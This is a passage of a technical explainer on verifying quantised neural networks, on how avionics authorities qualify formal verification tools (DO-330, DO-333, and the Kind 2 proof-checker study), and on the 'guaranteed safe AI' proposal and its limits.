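Developers often quantise a network by replacing its weights and activations with integers and a fixed scale. With a scale of 0.25, for example, the integer 3 stands for 0.75. This makes the network smaller and lets it run on processors without floating-point arithmetic, but it also changes the function the network computes. If labels A and B have the scores 0.26x and 0.24x, A scores higher for every positive x. With a scale of 0.25, both weights round to 0.25 and the labels tie. A proof about the original network therefore does not prove the same property of the quantised one,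 and the verifier has to analyse the integer version.

Integer addition gives the same result in every order as long as no intermediate sum goes out of range. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so a 32-bit sum can add about 131,000 products without overflowing. If a processor instead clips 8-bit sums to the range from −128 to 127, the order can change the result. For example, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, but 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100.

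Between layers, the program scales the sums down and rounds them. A MILP encoding can describe this exactly. If the program divides an integer z by 4 and rounds down, the result q satisfies

4q ≤ z ≤ 4q + 3, where q is a whole number.

*An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, encodes the bit-precise behaviour of quantised networks on processors that support only integer arithmetic. On most benchmarks, the method solved significantly more problems than earlier methods based on SMT solvers, and it took about a tenth of the time on problems that both could solve. Its guarantee applies to the running network only if the processor uses the same integer widths and rounding rules as the encoding.

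SMT solvers can represent a quantised network's integers as bit-vectors. These queries are often slower because every multiplication adds a circuit to the formula. Murray mentions a related tool, QNNVerifier, which translates the network into C and passes it to a software verifier, but notes that such tools remain limited to small networks. For a small quantised network, however, developers could use an LRAT certificate to get a checked proof about the program's exact integer arithmetic, as bv_decide does for other bit-vector statements.

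## What certification authorities ask of a verification tool

An aircraft manufacturer that relies on a solver has to convince a certification authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that it can do so safely. These authorities expect the manufacturer to show that it can trust the tool for one stated use in one project, a process called tool qualification. They do not declare a tool trustworthy in general, so the manufacturer has to qualify it again to use it on another aircraft system.

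The guidance comes from the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. DO-178C covers airborne software, DO-330 covers the tools that developers use to build and verify it, and DO-333 adds guidance for formal methods. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) recognises all three as an acceptable way to comply with airworthiness rules. A manufacturer may propose another way that ensures an equivalent level of software safety. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) has nearly the same content.

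### How the possible harm sets the level

DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels by how its failure would affect the aircraft, from Level A for the most critical software to Level E, which carries no obligations. According to *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, 2017), a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody checks the tool's output. An engineer who runs a solver only to look for bugs does not have to qualify it.

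The required rigour ranges from tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1), the strictest, to TQL-5. It depends on the software level and on the harm an error in the tool could do:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also replaces other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
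| Only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Code generators belong in the first row and most formal verification tools in the other two. Suppose a tool proves that a program never divides by zero. If the manufacturer uses the proof only to replace a source code review, the last row applies. If the manufacturer also uses it to skip tests of the compiled program, the middle row applies, because a false proof would then compromise two checks.

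TQL-5 has 14 objectives, all concerning the use of the tool. TQL-4 has 38, and many of the additional ones concern how the tool's developers specified, designed and tested it. Wagner and colleagues expect these to be hard to meet for university tools, whose developers may never have written the necessary documents.

Under these rules, a network verifier that replaces a review of Level A software would need TQL-5. If the manufacturer also used the proof to justify fewer robustness tests, the verifier would need TQL-4. If the verifier calls a commercial MILP solver, the manufacturer would probably also need development evidence from the solver's vendor.

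### What DO-333 adds

A qualified tool may still carry out an unsound method correctly, so DO-333 also sets conditions for the method itself:

- The notation must have a precise, mathematically defined syntax and meaning.
- The manufacturer must justify that the method is sound.
- The manufacturer must describe and justify every assumption of the analysis, for example about the target computer or the range of the data.

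Network verifiers show why the method and the tool need separate evidence. The average-pooling error in α,β-CROWN was a fault in the tool, so justifying bound propagation as a method would not have exposed it. Testing a tool may also miss the rare inputs on which an unsound method fails. The first condition is also a problem for networks stored in ONNX, because the format has no formally defined semantics.

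The organisers of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, noted that most practising engineers do not understand soundness well. DO-333 nevertheless made formal methods easier to use in certification. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, manufacturers no longer have to justify them as an alternative method. Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) explained that the draft of DO-333 applied only when a manufacturer wanted to replace some testing with formal analysis, and that the result had to be at least as good as the conventional approach.

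Under DO-333, a manufacturer can use a proof about source code as evidence about the compiled program only after verifying that compilation preserves the proved property. Some testing on the target computer is still necessary. FAS's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a paper from a group of aviation software specialists, is about claiming credit for compiled code in this way. For run-time errors such as overflow and division by zero, EASA also recommends that developers of Level A and B software consider protection while the program runs, since static analysis alone may not be enough.

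### Qualifying Kind 2 or its proof checker

Qualifying a checker could remove the need to qualify the solver, just as a verified checker can remove the solver from the trusted base of a proof. In *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, Tinelli (2015) asked how to reduce the burden of qualifying formal methods tools, which he described as complex, therefore error-prone, and often reliant on third-party tools. With encouragement from the FAA, NASA funded a study of both solver and checker qualification between 2014 and 2016. The avionics company Rockwell Collins led the study, and Tinelli's group at the University of Iowa took part.

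Wagner and colleagues chose Kind 2, an open-source model checker that uses an SMT solver. Their example was the part of a flight guidance system that switches between modes of operation. One of the company's tools translated a diagram of this logic into the programming language Lustre, and engineers translated the written requirements by hand. Kind 2 then had to prove that the logic met the requirements. The study covered only the qualification of the model checker, not of the translation tools.

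#### Direct qualification

Kind 2 could miss an error but not insert one, and its results did not justify skipping any other step, so it needed qualification at TQL-5. The team wrote 111 requirements for this use of Kind 2, covering the Lustre features it had to process, how it handled invalid input, and whether it correctly classified properties as true or false. The team then tested a specific version of Kind 2, running with a specific version of the SMT solver Z3, against each requirement.

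The tests revealed some errors in Kind 2. DO-330 permits a tool to have known errors as long as the manufacturer identifies their effects and restricts the tool's use accordingly. Certification experts at Rockwell Collins reviewed the documents and concluded that they met DO-330's requirements. The qualification was simulated, so no authority had to decide whether to accept it.

TQL-5 does not require anyone to examine how Kind 2 or Z3 works internally. The tests show that the tool behaved correctly on selected examples, but they give little protection against a false "unsatisfiable" result on an unusual formula.

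#### Qualification of the checker

For the second option, the team extended Kind 2 so that it produced proofs. Kind 2 proves that a bad state is unreachable by k-induction. It looks for a number k and a property S, at least as strong as the required property P, such that

1. S holds in the first k states of every run, and
2. whenever S holds in k consecutive states, it holds in the next one.

S then holds in every reachable state, and so does P. Any search method can supply S and k. Kind 2 reduces k and removes unnecessary parts of S. The SMT solver CVC4 then proves the conditions in small steps, which a separate program, Check-It, checks.

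This proof is about the formula inside Kind 2, so a faulty translation from Lustre could result in a correct proof about the wrong system. The team therefore added a second certificate. JKind, another model checker, translates the same Lustre file, and Kind 2 proves that the two translations always behave alike. Check-It checks this proof too. A mistake shared by both translators would go undetected. Wagner and colleagues considered this unlikely because different teams had written the tools in different programming languages. Still, JKind's design was inspired by an earlier version of Kind, so both teams could have misread Lustre in the same way.

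DO-330 explicitly allows a qualified tool to check the results of an unqualified one. The manufacturer has to consider whether both could fail for the same reason and what happens if the first tool produces a missing or malformed result. Check-It also needed TQL-5:

| | Kind 2 | Check-It |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements to test | 111 | 82 |
| Estimated effort | 100% | about 75% |
| Who must trust the SMT solver | The user | Nobody |
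| After an improvement to Kind 2 | Qualify again | No change if the proof format stays the same |
| Main difficulty | Specifying a complex tool | Explaining the approach to certification experts |

The trusted part of the second approach consists of about 5,300 lines of C++, 444 lines of proof rules and the assumption about the two translators. Because one unsound rule could allow false proofs, the team reviewed the rules by hand and used the review to design further tests. They did not formally prove the checker correct.

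Wagner and colleagues found no obstacle to either option. They judged that the proof checker gave greater assurance, but that it was not dramatically cheaper and was more likely to fail to convince the certification experts. They therefore expected most avionics companies to qualify the model checker directly. The proof checker would suit companies that want to keep updating their model checker or use several with the same proof format.

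This conclusion is partly due to the rules, which place both tools under TQL-5, so a manufacturer that supplies a checked proof for every verdict gets no reduction in the required level. The estimate also comes from a single study in which the team had to build the proof-producing version first. Being able to leave the search unqualified may be more useful for a network verifier whose search procedure changes often.

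### Machine learning in aircraft

Under DO-178C, developers trace every part of the code to a requirement, test each requirement, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. This process suits trained neural networks poorly. Developers cannot trace the value of an individual weight to a requirement, and a test on a single image may exercise every line of the program that runs the network while revealing little about how the network behaves on other images. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) identified such gaps and outlined what a new standard would need.

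EASA published the second issue of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in 2024. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as part of a team. The paper gives developers provisional objectives for "learning assurance", which covers the data, the training, the trained model and its implementation. One group of objectives concerns stability, which means that small changes in the input should not cause large changes in the output. EASA treats formal methods as one possible way to show stability, alongside testing, but does not require them. EASA and Collins Aerospace had already examined their use in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), using the example of a neural network that predicts when an aircraft component will wear out.

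Under the concept paper, developers also have to identify every conversion or optimisation made between the trained model and the program in the aircraft, and verify that none has harmed the properties established for the model. They also have to assess how differences between the training computer and the target hardware could affect the results. A proof about the real-number model would therefore be incomplete evidence. A developer could add a rounding bound such as Murray's, or repeat the verification on the final integer network.

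DO-330 remains the recognised guidance for the verification tool. To get certification credit for a robustness proof, a manufacturer would have to define the kinds of network and property it uses the verifier for, test the verifier on those kinds, and list the verifier's known errors. These steps would have helped catch Marabou's false proofs for vision transformers only if the tests had included such networks with properties they were known to violate. A VNN-COMP score would not be enough, because the competition does not test the tool for the manufacturer's particular use.

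SAE International and EUROCAE are also preparing an industry standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, through a joint committee they formed in 2019. In August 2025, EUROCAE (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September. At a meeting with the FAA that month, the committee presented *ARP6983 / ED-324* and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In its list of the committee's work, EUROCAE gives June 2027 as the target for explanatory material and for an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

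Once the standard is published, the authorities still have to recognise it before it becomes an accepted route to certification. In their 2017 guidance, EASA and the FAA recognise DO-178C, DO-330 and DO-333. That guidance predates ED-324, and the FAA still listed its version as active in 2026. Until the authorities recognise a standard for learned components, a manufacturer has to agree with them on what evidence each network needs.

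### The verifier in guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying proof to far more general AI systems. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must produce an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

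The guarantee may be a limit on a probability. If A is the AI system, W the world model and S the specification, a certificate might establish

P(A violates S in W) ≤ 0.000001.

Sampling a million situations without finding a violation does not prove that the probability of a violation is below one in a million. If the true probability is one in a million, a million samples will contain no violation about 37% of the time. The paper ranks verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to formal proof.

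This proposal requires more of the verifier than aviation guidance does, because DO-330 allows a tool's verdict to be used without a proof once the tool has been tested sufficiently. It is closer to the second option in the Kind 2 study, in which the tool produces a certificate and a separate program checks it. Current certificates for neural networks cover at most a few thousand neurons, while large language models have billions of weights. The proposal does not depend entirely on closing this gap, because an AI system could instead write a smaller program or propose a plan, together with a proof that a checker can confirm before anyone acts on the output.

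The world model is harder to replace. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, and that guarantees about the physical world need models and measurements that nobody can supply for the most serious threats. To prove a molecule harmless, for example, a verifier would need an accurate model of the human body. Dickson adds that a proof about a machine's design does not show that a particular machine still matches the design, so someone would have to keep inspecting it.

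Supporters can reply that a guarantee is useful even if it depends on explicit assumptions, and that a cautious model can allow more outcomes than are possible. Like an over-approximation of a network, such a model causes false alarms rather than false proofs, provided it includes everything that can happen. For a ReLU neuron, a short proof shows that two lines bound every possible output. No comparable proof exists for a model of a human body or an economy, so the evidence for the model has to come from experiment. DO-333 likewise requires manufacturers to justify their assumptions about the target computer, but they can test that computer directly.
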